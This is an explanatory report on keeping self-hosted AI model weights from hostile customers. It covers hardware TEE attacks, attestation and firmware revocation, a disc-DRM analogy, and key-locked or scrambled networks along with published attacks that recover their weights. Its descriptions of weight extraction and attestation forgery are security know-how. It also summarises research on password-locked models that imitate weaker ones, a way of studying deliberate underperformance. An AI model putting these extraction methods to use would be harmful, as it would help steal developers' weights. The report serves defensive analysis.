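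Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of Xeon server processors that the research covers, and maintains the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair the memory encryption in existing chips with a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions. A fix would need new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for it unrealistic as of 2026.

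This is a reasonable position for a product sold mainly to cloud tenants. A tenant can choose a data centre with good guards, and stronger encryption would make everyone's memory slower or smaller. But when a developer's model runs on a customer's hardware, the customer is the attacker that the chip makers exclude. NVIDIA's threat model also leaves out physical attacks, so no company whose chips protect the weights promises to protect them from an owner who opens the machine.

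Mior and Skyfall are different because AMD does claim to protect virtual machines from a hostile hypervisor. The Mior paper adds that AMD explicitly distrusts the BIOS. AMD's fixes are dated August 2026, and the company planned to send server makers the Skyfall update in November and the Mior update in December. How much the updates help a developer depends on whether it can make customers install them.

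### Skill, risk and tamper detection

The parts for a physical attack on a TEE cost almost nothing compared with a server that can run a large model. Companies that rely on TEEs have often argued that such attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment, but the claim about expensive equipment is now very weak.

The skill required is still a real obstacle. University teams who specialise in hardware security developed these attacks, and a customer would have to adapt one to its exact server without crashing it. Published designs and code make this easier, but an ordinary IT department would still lack the expertise. As with Denuvo, though, a determined customer only has to find one capable team.

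The customer also risks getting caught. The essay on physical integrity describes an interposer attack in a large cloud data centre as "loud", because a chain of people would have to bring in the equipment, install it and keep quiet. A customer in its own building doesn't need to get past guards, but several employees would probably know about the attack, and any of them could tell the developer or a regulator. For a bank, that risk may matter much more than the technical difficulty.

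Tamper detection, as on Cirrascale's air-gapped server for Gemini, could make the attack harder, because a customer would have to defeat the sensors before reaching the memory modules. TEE.fail and DDRop don't test such defences, since neither required getting through a sealed, alarmed case.

Simple seals, which show that someone has opened a machine, offer much less protection. They help only if the developer can inspect them, and a customer who plans to refuse revocation can also refuse the inspection. DDRop's interposer is small and quick to install, so a customer might have removed it long before an inspector arrives.

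None of this protects against Mior or Skyfall, because neither attack requires touching the memory modules. A sealed server would also need to stop the customer from changing the BIOS or taking over the hypervisor. The customer would then own the machine but have little control over it, which may be acceptable for a rented appliance but much less so for a ministry that insists on inspecting everything it runs.

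### Proving where the machine is

Another defence is to release keys only to machines in places the developer trusts. Ordinary attestation can't establish where a machine is. According to the essay on physical integrity, anyone can take the firmware Google publishes for its cloud, run it on suitable hardware in a basement, and get TDX attestation that looks exactly like attestation from a Google data centre.

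After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began adding checks on where machines are located. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions, one that proves a machine is inside a secure cloud facility and one that lists individual processors known to be in safe places. In a project called Proof of Cloud, human witnesses verify that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control. According to the essay on physical integrity, this requires checking every processor, which would be hard on a large scale. More automated versions exist only as specifications.

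Intel has proposed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the organisation that runs a machine signs a statement that it controls that machine. According to the essay, Intel had published the specification but not yet released the tools. *TEE Anchor* also proposes endorsement by an organisation as a response to physical attacks, with a design meant to work across TEEs from different makers.

These schemes work well for cloud tenants, who can choose an operator they trust. The operator of a self-hosted model is the customer, so even an accurate endorsement would only confirm that the machine is held by the person most likely to attack it. A list of approved processors would still have some value because it would stop the customer from using a key taken from a spare machine, forcing them to risk damaging the server they depend on.

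Location checks are much more useful if someone other than the customer looks after the hardware. A bank could put its server in an independent data centre, where the bank could use the machine but not open it. Amazon's AI Factories offer some of the same benefit, although the building belongs to the customer. The customer's data would still be on dedicated hardware, possibly in the right country. But a customer who chose self-hosting to keep outsiders away from its servers would have to give up that protection.

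An independent site may also fail to protect the weights from a government. De Meulemeester and colleagues include access compelled by law enforcement or governments among the ways an attacker might reach a server. A ministry that wants to keep a revoked model could order a data centre in its own country to open the rack, and perhaps forbid the staff from telling the developer.

### Which customers could do it

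Most hospitals, banks and law firms are unlikely to try to extract the weights, for the same legal and commercial reasons that would deter them from cracking a licence check. The TEE is still useful with these customers, even though experts can break it, because it prevents an administrator from casually copying the weights.

An intruder or a dishonest employee is a greater concern at such organisations. Someone who has taken over the servers remotely can't install an interposer, but could try an attack like Skyfall on an unpatched machine. A technician with access to the server room could install DDRop's device in minutes, though they would also need control of the server's software. Either attacker could take the weights even if the customer's management didn't want to keep them.

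A rival AI laboratory or a large technology company is much better able to extract the weights. It may already employ people who understand processor firmware and memory, and the weights of a leading model could be worth a great deal to it. Legal risk might still deter such a company, but if it doesn't, a developer would be unwise to rely on the hardware to protect the weights. It is safer to keep the most valuable models on machines that such a customer can't open.

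State laboratories and military agencies are the hardest case. They can bring together hardware specialists, and the threat of a lawsuit may not deter them. Many also want air-gapped machines, which give them plenty of time and prevent the developer from monitoring them remotely. A developer that gives such a customer a server with current Intel or AMD processors should assume that the customer can get the weights out.

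## Can broken hardware be shut out again?

When researchers find a flaw in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the chip maker can often fix it, and key brokers can then refuse machines that lack the fix. Intel calls this TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software that a TEE's security depends on. Recovery works well when new firmware can repair the flaw and the customer is honest, but it protects much less against a customer who wants to keep a model, because that customer can copy the weights before the fix arrives and install the fix afterwards.

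### From a reported flaw to a refused key

Suppose researchers find a flaw in the processor that a hospital uses for its self-hosted model. They report it privately to the chip maker, which usually asks them to say nothing until it has a fix. The maker writes new microcode or firmware and sends it to the companies that build servers. Those companies turn it into a BIOS update for each of their machines, and the hospital installs the update.

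The new firmware has a higher security version number, which the maker raises when it fixes a security flaw. The processor includes this number in its attestation evidence, so a remote key broker can check whether the hospital has the fix.

The hospital can't edit the number undetected, because the number also determines which key signs the evidence. An AMD processor derives its attestation key from a secret in the chip combined with its firmware versions. The IETF, an internet standards body, explains that each certificate therefore covers one physical processor with one set of firmware. After an update, the processor signs with a new key, and the broker needs a new certificate from AMD to check the signature. A processor running the old firmware can't produce the new key.

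Finally, the developer raises the minimum version in the broker's policy, so an unpatched server gets no key the next time it starts. The chip maker doesn't enforce this step. Intel lets whoever verifies the evidence choose the checks, including the required version.

### How Intel, AMD and NVIDIA publish the status

Intel publishes signed data that a broker uses to give each machine a label, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". Other labels cover machines that have the latest fixes but still carry some risk. According to Intel, "ConfigurationNeeded" can mean that the owner has left a risky processor setting on. "SWHardeningNeeded" means that the software inside the TEE needs protections of its own. Intel's data can't show whether the software has them, so a model's developer would have to check before approving it.

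Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five of these recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026, or about one every six months. Some need a new BIOS from the server maker. The February 2026 recovery needed only a new version of the software module that runs TDX, which some machines can install without restarting.

Intel publishes the stricter data on the day it discloses the flaws, but a broker gets it 12 months later unless it asks for the "early" version. A broker with default settings will therefore judge machines by the older standard until 10 February 2027, a year after Intel disclosed the February flaws. Anyone using a broker to protect weights should change that setting.

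AMD instead publishes security bulletins that list minimum version numbers. For the Fabricked attack, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives a minimum SEV-SNP firmware version of 5 on the EPYC 9005 series and 28 on the 9004 series. The developer has to turn each bulletin into a separate rule for every processor family it accepts.

A rule that compares only version numbers can miss a fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a fix that appears as a single bit in the platform information. On the EPYC 7003 series, AMD left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so a broker checking only that number would have treated fixed and unfixed machines alike.

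The broker also has to consider whether the customer can return to older firmware. AMD distinguishes the current version, which is running, from the committed version, which sets the limit on rollback. If the broker checks only the current version, a customer might be able to pass with new firmware and then return to a flawed version. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) warns server owners that rolling back to firmware from before a 2024 patch could reopen the code-execution flaw.

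NVIDIA publishes signed reference measurements for its GPU driver and firmware versions, and runs an online service that reports whether a GPU's certificate is still valid. The broker compares the GPU's evidence with the reference measurements and can require a minimum version. The developer has to follow bulletins from both NVIDIA and the processor's maker, and the broker has to withhold the key if either the processor or a GPU fails its check.

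### The months around the November 2026 flaws

Mior and Skyfall, two attacks on AMD processors that researchers made public in the week of 9 November 2026, show how long it can take to shut out broken hardware. According to The Hacker News, AMD's firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall are both dated 12 August. AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, with fixes for embedded chips to follow.

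Customers wait longer than those dates suggest. AMD (2026) says in an earlier bulletin that its platform firmware dates refer to when server makers receive the firmware, and it tells customers to ask those companies for the BIOS update.

Suppose a server maker receives the Mior firmware in mid-December and needs six weeks to test it, and the hospital installs the update at the end of February. For about three and a half months after the disclosure, the hospital's evidence has the same status as that of a customer who is using the flaw to steal weights, so the broker must accept both or refuse both. Attackers can also start from the researchers' source code, which *Mior* (2026) links to.

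AMD managed a safer order with two earlier flaws.

| Flaw | Platform firmware sent to makers of ordinary servers | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
| Code execution on the security processor | 10 November to 15 December 2025 | 11 August 2026 |
| Skyfall | Planned for November 2026 | Week of 9 November 2026 |
| Mior | Planned for December 2026 | Week of 9 November 2026 |

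Server makers received the fix for Fabricked roughly four months before outsiders learned how the attack worked, which gave them time to prepare BIOS updates and gave honest customers some time to install them. But secrecy also delays the brokers in rejecting vulnerable versions. Researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and AMD published the minimum version numbers the following April. During those eight months, the developer had no public reason to raise its minimum version, and a customer who had found the same flaw independently could have used it.

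A machine with every available fix may still be vulnerable. Mior exploits a different flaw from Fabricked, so it worked on machines that had the Fabricked fix. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that used gaps in AMD's fixes for a group of flaws disclosed in July 2025. An up-to-date status therefore shows only that the machine has the published fixes, and a well-funded customer may know of unpublished flaws.

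### Grace periods for honest sites

A developer could avoid the months of shared status by refusing every unpatched machine on the day of disclosure. Intel warns that an immediate change of status "could potentially deny service to a large percentage" of a service's users, and recommends considering a grace period. If the server maker has no update yet, the hospital cannot get its model back until one is released.

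Stricter checks also make a vendor's mistakes more disruptive. In May 2025, Intel's stricter, early data wrongly listed a BIOS update as required for some machines that needed only new microcode loaded by the operating system. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* blamed an "implementation oversight" and described the service as "over-enforcing" the requirement. The error affected only verifiers that had requested the early data, which a careful developer would do.

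Intel stops assessing a processor for new flaws once it reaches the end of its servicing life. From the next recovery onwards, the processor can't get a positive attestation result. A hospital that expected to use its server for ten years could lose the model even though the server still works.

The danger of a grace period depends on who controls it. Intel describes how an operator can create one by downloading the verification data the day before stricter data appears and using the old copy until it expires. This is convenient for a company patching hundreds of its own machines, but if the broker is on the customer's premises, the customer could use the same method to delay the new rules. On an air-gapped site, a customer who can set back the broker's clock might make expired data look current.

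A lease adds to the delay from a grace period. Suppose a broker uses Intel's default data and grants 90-day leases. A machine that lacks only the February 2026 fixes could renew its lease on 9 February 2027 and run until 10 May, fifteen months after Intel disclosed the flaws.

A developer can shorten this period by setting a different deadline for each flaw. If a flaw lets the machine's owner read protected memory and attack code is already public, the deadline should be days or weeks for any customer who can get the update. Most other flaws can wait for the next maintenance visit. For air-gapped sites, the developer could require fresh attestation evidence with every lease renewal, so that the courier who brings the renewal also brings the firmware it requires.

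### Customers who refuse the update, or install it too late

A customer can always decline to install new firmware, but this doesn't help much if the developer controls the broker, because the machine can't get another key or lease renewal once the grace period ends. A copy already running without a lease is unaffected.

TCB recovery can't protect weights that someone has already decrypted and copied, however quickly the chip maker acts. A dishonest customer can use the flaw to copy the weights to an ordinary disk, then patch the server on schedule. This can serve the customer better than refusing the update, because the patched server meets all of the broker's requirements. The developer can later revoke the model by withholding its key, but the customer no longer needs the key to use the copied weights.

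### Flaws that no update can repair

Intel can update most of the trusted computing base, but not the processor's circuitry or the fuses that hold its cryptographic keys. The interposer attacks exploit memory encryption built into that circuitry, and AMD plans no fix for its processors either, so a broker has no higher version number to require. A fully updated machine can still be open to these attacks, which is why the evidence forged in TEE.fail passed as "UpToDate".

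The developer could refuse to deploy on any affected processor. Since the attacks affect current server TEEs from both major makers, this would exclude nearly every customer until better hardware arrives. It might still be reasonable for an exceptionally dangerous model.

An attacker who steals a chip's root seed can also fake its firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that extracted this seed from EPYC Milan processors. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the attestation key for any firmware version, including one the machine has never run, and sign false evidence that the machine has the latest fixes.

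The team searched AMD's old security bulletins and chose a firmware flaw from 2021. The bulletins contain few technical details, so the team studied the firmware to work out how to exploit the flaw. The method only requires running code on one firmware version that the machine will accept, even one that is years out of date. A flaw that AMD had already dealt with could therefore damage trust in machines that appear fully patched.

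### Which key did the thief take?

If a single attestation key leaks, the chip maker can revoke that key's certificate without rejecting the whole processor family. It adds the certificate to a certificate revocation list, a signed list that verifiers check before accepting evidence. A broker can also keep its own list of banned chips. Neither method affects other customers, but someone has to know which key to ban.

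Pogorelec writes that a key broker using the Weight Custody Manifest checks revocation status. But the revocation list contains only keys that someone has reported or discovered. A hostile customer who has taken a key from its own processor has no reason to report it, and the signatures the customer forges with it look genuine.

The developer might notice a careless thief. If evidence from the same chip arrives from two cities within an hour, at least one of the requests is suspicious. Twelve key requests in a month from a server that normally restarts once are also reason to call the customer. But a customer needs to forge evidence only once, and can do so from its usual network when it would normally restart the server, so the broker's log would show nothing unusual. An employee's report of the theft is probably better evidence than the log.

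Honest owners may not know whether someone attacked their processor before they bought it. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod pointed out that an attacker could extract a key from a second-hand processor and use it years later. Elod asked how an owner could restore trust in such a machine and how long verifiers would take to reject the stolen key. Nobody had replied by November 2025.

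A factory reset may eventually help shut out broken hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that a reset gives an Intel machine a new platform identity, so an operator's signed endorsement of the old identity no longer applies. A verifier that requires a current endorsement would then reject evidence forged under the old identity. This would help a bank that buys a used server and locks it in a guarded room, but it wouldn't stop a customer willing to attack the machine again after the reset.

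### How AACS revoked broken disc players

Film studios have faced the same problem for two decades. Like model developers, they give customers encrypted files and rely on the customers' own equipment to keep the keys secret. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts films on Blu-ray discs and on the discontinued HD DVD format.

Each licensed player holds a set of secret device keys. Each disc carries a media key block, which contains several copies of the same media key, each encrypted under a different key. A player uses one of its device keys to unlock the media key, which it needs to decrypt the film. To revoke a player, the body that runs AACS issues a new block that the player's device keys can't unlock. Studios put this block on new discs. Other players have different combinations of keys, so they can still play the new discs.

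AACS keys began to leak almost immediately. In February 2007, hobbyists on an internet forum published device keys from WinDVD, a PC video player, and a "processing key", an intermediate key that worked for all the discs then on sale. AACS revoked the exposed keys that spring. WinDVD's maker released an update with new keys, which legitimate users had to install to keep watching films.

The new media key blocks locked out the old version of WinDVD, but people were sharing a processing key for the new discs by the end of May, about when the discs reached the shops. The media key blocks on discs already sold were pressed into the plastic and could not be changed, so the leaked keys from February still open those discs today.

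Later attackers made revocation harder by publishing less. SlySoft sold a program that decrypted discs but hid the keys it used, so AACS couldn't read them from a forum and ban them. The designers had prepared for this with a form of tracing. A disc can hold slightly different versions of some scenes, and each player can decrypt only one version of each, so a pirated copy gives clues about which player's keys the pirate used. This method needs pirated copies to examine, though, and a company that secretly runs a stolen model in its own building doesn't publish copies of it.

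AACS later ran into the limits of TCB recovery. To play 4K Blu-ray discs, PC programs had to keep their secrets inside Intel's SGX. Researchers found that one such program, PowerDVD, fell short of its intended security. They thought this was probably because Intel's updates took a long time and owners had to install them by hand, which forced the vendor to choose between security and keeping its customers' films playing.

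### New models and old models

An AI developer can encrypt each new model with a new key, as the studios did with new discs, and release that key only to machines with the latest firmware, or only to processors without a known hardware flaw. A customer with a broken machine doesn't get the new model but can still use any older model they have already extracted.

Unlike the studios, the developer can apply new rules to old models, because an encrypted model still needs a key from the broker, whereas a disc contains everything a player needs. If a hospital's server becomes insecure but nobody has extracted the weights, raising the minimum version protects even a model installed two years ago, starting at its next restart or lease renewal.

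New releases also give customers a reason to install updates. WinDVD's users installed the update because they wanted to keep watching films, and a bank that wants next year's model will probably update its firmware to get it. This incentive is weakest for customers who expect the developer to cut them off, since updating won't get them next year's model.

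## Can the model itself be built to fail without a key?

Releasing a key only to attested hardware requires a trusted execution environment (TEE) that can hold and run the whole model, and many devices don't have one. Researchers have therefore tried to build key-locked networks, which are neural networks that the developer alters so that they perform poorly without a secret key. The customer can copy the weights, but the copies should be useless without the key.

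Building models to fail without a key hasn't worked well so far. Researchers have broken several prominent locks for language models within about two years of publication, and the locks best suited to revocation still need a TEE to keep the key from the customer.

### Devices with small TEEs

The TEEs in phones and laptops usually have far too little memory for a language model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists 16 to 64 megabytes for TrustZone, Arm's TEE for phones and similar devices, and about 128 megabytes for the first version of Intel's SGX. A single weight matrix from LLaMA-3 8B, a fairly small language model, takes about 224 megabytes in the number format that this kind of protection needs.

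These TEEs are also slow because they run on the main processor without the GPU's help. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that running an entire language model inside one makes the model roughly 50 times slower. Confidential GPUs avoid this problem, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature support is largely limited to recent NVIDIA server hardware. A company that wants to put a private model in a laptop, a car or an older server needs another method.

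Partial TEE protection is the usual compromise. The TEE stores a small secret and runs the less demanding computations, while an ordinary GPU runs the large matrix multiplications. The customer can read everything on the GPU, so anything placed there has to be useless without the secret.

Early versions kept a few layers of the model in the TEE and left the rest readable. A thief could copy the readable layers and train replacements for the missing ones. Li and colleagues used less than 1 percent of the original training data to try this against DarkneTZ, a design that protects the last layers. Their copies were on average 1.73 times as accurate as copies made without seeing any weights. Leaving the whole model readable raised the figure only to 2.5. Later designs therefore scramble the weights in every layer.

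### A lock on three columns

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, called a matrix. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the matrix has three columns:

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for the first input | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Weight for the second input | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Each column produces one output. Column A gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, column B gives 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13, and column C gives 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The correct result is (5, 13, 2).

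Before delivery, the developer shuffles the columns into the order C, A, B. The GPU now calculates (2, 5, 13) instead of (5, 13, 2). If the next layer has the weights (1, 0, 3), it should produce 5 × 1 + 13 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 11, but the shuffled numbers give 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 13 × 3 = 41. After dozens of layers, the errors make the model's answers worthless.

The key is the order C, A, B. A TEE that holds the key can put the GPU's results back in the order (5, 13, 2) before the next layer uses them. Rearranging numbers takes far less work than multiplying them, so even a slow TEE can keep up.

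Three columns have only six possible orders, which a customer could try in a moment, but the number of possible orders for a layer with 4,096 columns is about 13,000 digits long. Nobody will find the right order by guessing, so attackers look for clues in the scrambled weights or in the numbers that pass between the TEE and the GPU.

### Shuffling a whole language model

TransLinkGuard applies this kind of shuffle throughout a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Each layer has its own secret order, and the model can't answer a request correctly unless the TEE rearranges the numbers as they pass from one layer to the next.

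This is useful for revocation because if the TEE's software stops when a lease expires, the customer is left with only shuffled weights. Li and colleagues contrast this with schemes that hand over a key once, after which anyone can copy the model and the key together.

The customer might still discover the order by comparing what enters the TEE with what leaves it. If (5, 13, 2) goes in and (2, 5, 13) comes out, the reordering is obvious. TransLinkGuard therefore adds random noise to the numbers before they leave the TEE and removes its effect when the GPU returns the result.

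The three-column matrix can illustrate this if we ignore the shuffle. The TEE adds the noise (10, 20) to the input (2, 1) and sends the sum, (12, 21), to the GPU. The GPU multiplies this by the matrix and returns (75, 153, 42). The noise alone would have produced (70, 140, 40), so the TEE subtracts that and gets the correct result, (5, 13, 2).

In Li and colleagues' tests, the TEE's extra work was less than 0.1 percent of the model's total computation, and accuracy hardly changed. The protection also looked strong, since LLaMA2-7B answered 42.68 percent of the questions correctly on a test of school mathematics and a thief's copy only 0.47 percent. But the thieves in these tests only tried to restore the missing parts of the model by training, and none of them analysed the noise.

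### Noise that repeats

To remove the noise, the TEE needs the product of the noise and the matrix. If the noise is completely new each time, computing that product takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid. When Saini and colleagues built such a system for LLaMA-3 8B, it took 187 seconds to produce the first token in response to a short prompt.

A practical system prepares a few noise patterns in advance, stores the effect of each, and mixes them in new random proportions for each calculation. With ten patterns, the wait for the first token fell to 3.61 seconds, and the memory needed for each layer fell from 224 megabytes to about 0.7.

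This shortcut creates a flaw because every mixture is made from the same ten patterns, spread across thousands of numbers. An attacker who observes enough mixtures can work out what the noise has in common and filter it out, which reveals the secret order. Saini and colleagues measured how long this takes for a single layer.

| Model | Size of one weight matrix | Time to recover one layer's secrets |
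|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 224 MB | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 441 MB | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 896 MB | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 3.25 GB | 100.7 minutes |

At this speed, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours, and the 126 layers of the 405B model would take nearly nine days. The program used only one processor thread, so a serious attacker could probably go much faster. The attack doesn't require breaking into the TEE, and it works even if the developer has never published a related model.

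The recovered copy of LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34 percent on a mathematics test, the same as the original. It also ran about 13 times as fast as the protected version, producing 240 tokens per second instead of 18. That speed gives customers a reason to break the lock even if they don't expect a dispute.

Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of a TransLinkGuard-like system, not a commercial product. The original design specifies only that the developer or the TEE can calculate the noise's effect in advance, not that the noise comes from a small set of reusable patterns. But the speed measurements suggest that a large model would probably need a shortcut like this. Using more patterns, or a random selection of them each time, slowed the attack but didn't stop it.

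A developer could instead supply a large stock of noise and have the TEE use each item only once. Based on Saini and colleagues' memory figures, LLaMA-3 8B would need about 2.4 megabytes of noise for every token it processes, so 10,000 tokens of conversation would use up about 24 gigabytes. The stock would also serve as a work budget and, like other work budgets, would need a secure counter to stop the customer from reusing it.

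### Comparing scrambled weights with a public model

Many companies make their models by training a public model further on private data. This is much cheaper than training from scratch, but the finished weights stay close to the public ones, so an attacker can compare the two.

In the small example, suppose the public model has the columns (1, 3), (4, 6) and (0, 2), and the customer's shuffled matrix has the columns (0, 2), (1, 3) and (4, 5). Anyone can work out the original order by matching each shuffled column to the most similar column in the public model.

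Some designs also multiply each column by a secret number, but this doesn't help much. A column of weights has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Multiplying it by a positive number changes its length, and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can use these directions to match scrambled columns to public ones. They then proposed a stronger scheme, ArrowCloak, which tilts every arrow by adding varying amounts of one secret arrow.

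Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak after about a year. ArrowCloak shifts every column along the same secret direction, so an attacker can detect that direction by examining all the columns together. Liu and colleagues found and removed it, then recovered between 99.92 and 100 percent of the hidden order in six tests. Their copies of three text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54 percent of test inputs. The attack required only the scrambled weights and the public model, with no requests to the protected model.

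ArrowCloak's designers had also argued mathematically that it was secure, by linking it to Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is very hard and use as a basis for encryption. The argument required showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. According to Liu and colleagues, the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like Learning with Errors, which proves nothing about how hard ArrowCloak is to break.

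An obvious fix is to use more secret arrows. Liu and colleagues tried up to 512 on BERT-base, a small language model whose columns typically contain 768 numbers. They still recovered 99.98 percent of the hidden order, but their copy agreed with the original on only 48.05 percent of inputs, down from 95.53 percent with 64 arrows. Since the task was to classify text as positive or negative, the copy did no better than random guessing. The extra arrows protected the model's abilities against this attack, but for a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, correcting for 512 arrows takes about a third more multiplications than running the layer inside the TEE.

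### One formula for seven locks

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that this conflict between cost and secrecy affects a whole group of designs. They rewrote the scrambling steps of seven published schemes, including TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, as versions of one formula:

scrambled weights = (W + S + L) D Π

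Here W is the original matrix. S changes a small number of individual weights, L adds a pattern built from a few secret directions, D stretches or shrinks the columns, and Π shuffles them. Six of the seven schemes use only one of these four operations.

All four take little computation to undo, but each leaves something visible. S leaves most of the weights unchanged. L affects only a few directions, so an attacker can ignore those and compare the rest. D and Π resize and move the columns but never combine them. A completely random mask would hide everything, but removing it would take the TEE as much computation as running the layer itself. A lock that takes little enough computation to be useful must therefore be simple in some way that an attacker can look for.

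Zhou and colleagues built one attack for the whole group and tested it on four models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 1.5 billion weights. Their substitutes were about 90 percent accurate on average, compared with 91 percent for full access to the weights and about 63 percent for a substitute trained without the weights. Even combining all four operations made almost no difference.

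The attack needs the public model that the developer started from, plus up to 1 percent as much task data as the developer used for training. It would be much harder to use against a laboratory that trains its own model from scratch and never publishes a version of it. The tests involved choosing from fixed categories, such as positive or negative, so they don't show how well a substitute would write long answers or code.

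Some of these schemes change their secret keys regularly, which is normally good practice. Zhou and colleagues found that this can backfire here, because each change gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights to compare. A developer that uses leases should therefore be careful about scrambling the weights again at each renewal, and can renew only the permission instead.

### Two stronger schemes

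Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger lock that mixes columns. In the small example, the developer might replace column A with twice column A plus three times column B, which gives (14, 21). This new column doesn't resemble any single column of the public model. The scheme mixes the rows in a similar way.

Against the same attack, this lock cut the substitutes' average accuracy to 62 percent, roughly what an attacker gets without the weights. It took 903 milliseconds for one block of BERT-base, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923. Some leakage doesn't show in the average. On one task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the substitute was 67 percent accurate, compared with 51 percent for one trained without the weights.

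The bigger limitation is that Zhou and colleagues tested the new lock only against an attack designed for the old ones. They acknowledge this, leave attacks adapted to it for future work and claim no formal guarantee. ArrowCloak also looked strong against the attack it was meant to stop, so this result is encouraging but not enough reason to trust the lock with a valuable model.

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the TEE to scramble the whole model once. After that, the TEE handles only the input and output of each request, so the GPU can run every layer without stopping. Answers take 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as with an unprotected model, which is still eight or nine times faster than running everything inside the TEE.

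Mao and colleagues say they have proved that Amulet's scrambled weights reveal no information about the originals. This is a much stronger claim than ArrowCloak's, and outsiders should check it carefully before a developer relies on it. The largest models they tested were also of the GPT-2 type, which dates from 2019. To be able to revoke a model, the developer would also have to add a lease, because a device that has downloaded the model and its key never has to contact the developer again.

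### Keys built in during training

An older group of locks makes the network depend on a key from the start. *RBNN* (2021) credits Chakraborty and colleagues with the first hardware-based version. The developer trains the network with a secret key that changes each neuron's output, so the weights work properly only with that key. *Older and Wiser* (2024) explains that the customer's chip stores the key and applies it with modified arithmetic circuits.

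Such a lock needs special chips, so it can't protect a model on the servers customers already own. *RBNN* also points out that the developer has to know the key during training. Training a large language model separately for every customer would be far too expensive, so customers would presumably share a key. Changing that key to revoke one customer's model would then affect the others too.

Later designs avoid some of these problems. *Deep-Lock* (2020) protects a network with components borrowed from ordinary encryption, and a wrong key makes the network classify inputs at random. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a network to work well only when a signal tied to one device accompanies the input. The paper also considers an attacker who knows about the defence and searches for a substitute signal. A customer who controls the device could instead try to record the real signal on its way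 to the network.

Passport layers, which come from research on proving who owns a network, have a similar weakness. A passport is a secret set of numbers. The network combines it with the weights to calculate how much to scale and shift the output of certain layers, and a forged passport gives the wrong values. But the correct values are the same for every input, so a customer who has run the network once with a genuine passport can save them and never need the passport again.

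### Passwords for hidden abilities

Developers can also train a language model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to find out whether safety testers could uncover abilities that a model doesn't normally show. Their results also indicate how well such a lock would hold up on a customer's machine.

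Researchers trained models to give their best answers when a password was present and to imitate a much weaker model when it was absent. In one test, a coding model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to restore the locked abilities without the password by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on a small number of examples.

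For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single good example was often enough to restore most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Fine-tuning on one locked ability could also restore others, even if they had different passwords. In separate tests with no good examples, scoring the model's own attempts and rewarding the better ones still often recovered most of the performance.

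The lock held up better when the task was to explain why a piece of code was wrong. Fine-tuning on reference explanations improved the model but never fully restored its performance, probably because it couldn't imitate those explanations well. Poor examples also restored less performance than good ones. But fine-tuning on answers in the style of the unlocked model restored performance almost completely in every task. A former customer is likely to have plenty of these answers, because the model produced them while the licence was valid.

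More recent work on locking features mostly assumes that the developer runs the model. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) aims to let chatbot companies sell abilities such as mathematics or coding separately. It rejects passwords because customers can share them and someone who has the weights can extract them. It compares four earlier password schemes and finds that all of them damaged the abilities meant to stay available, though the one from Hofstätter and colleagues resisted manipulative prompts better than the others.

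Locket instead attaches a small add-on, called an adapter, for each ability a customer hasn't bought. The adapter makes the model refuse requests that need that ability. In tests, the model refused all ordinary requests for locked abilities, attackers got around the refusals less than 5 percent of the time, and the remaining abilities lost less than 7 percent of their performance.

This works because the company decides which adapters to attach. The original weights are unchanged, so a customer with a readable copy could leave the adapters out. He and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can restore locked abilities for anyone who has the weights. The method could still be useful in a TEE that protects the whole model. If a developer found that its model was dangerously good at cyberattacks, it could approve only software that includes an adapter locking that ability, and let a hospital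 keep using the model for everything else.

### Attacks that still work after revocation

A customer who has used a password or passport can record it, and the developer cannot take it back. Keeping the key in a TEE avoids this problem, but a customer who works out the secret order of the columns can put the weights back in order and run the model without the TEE.

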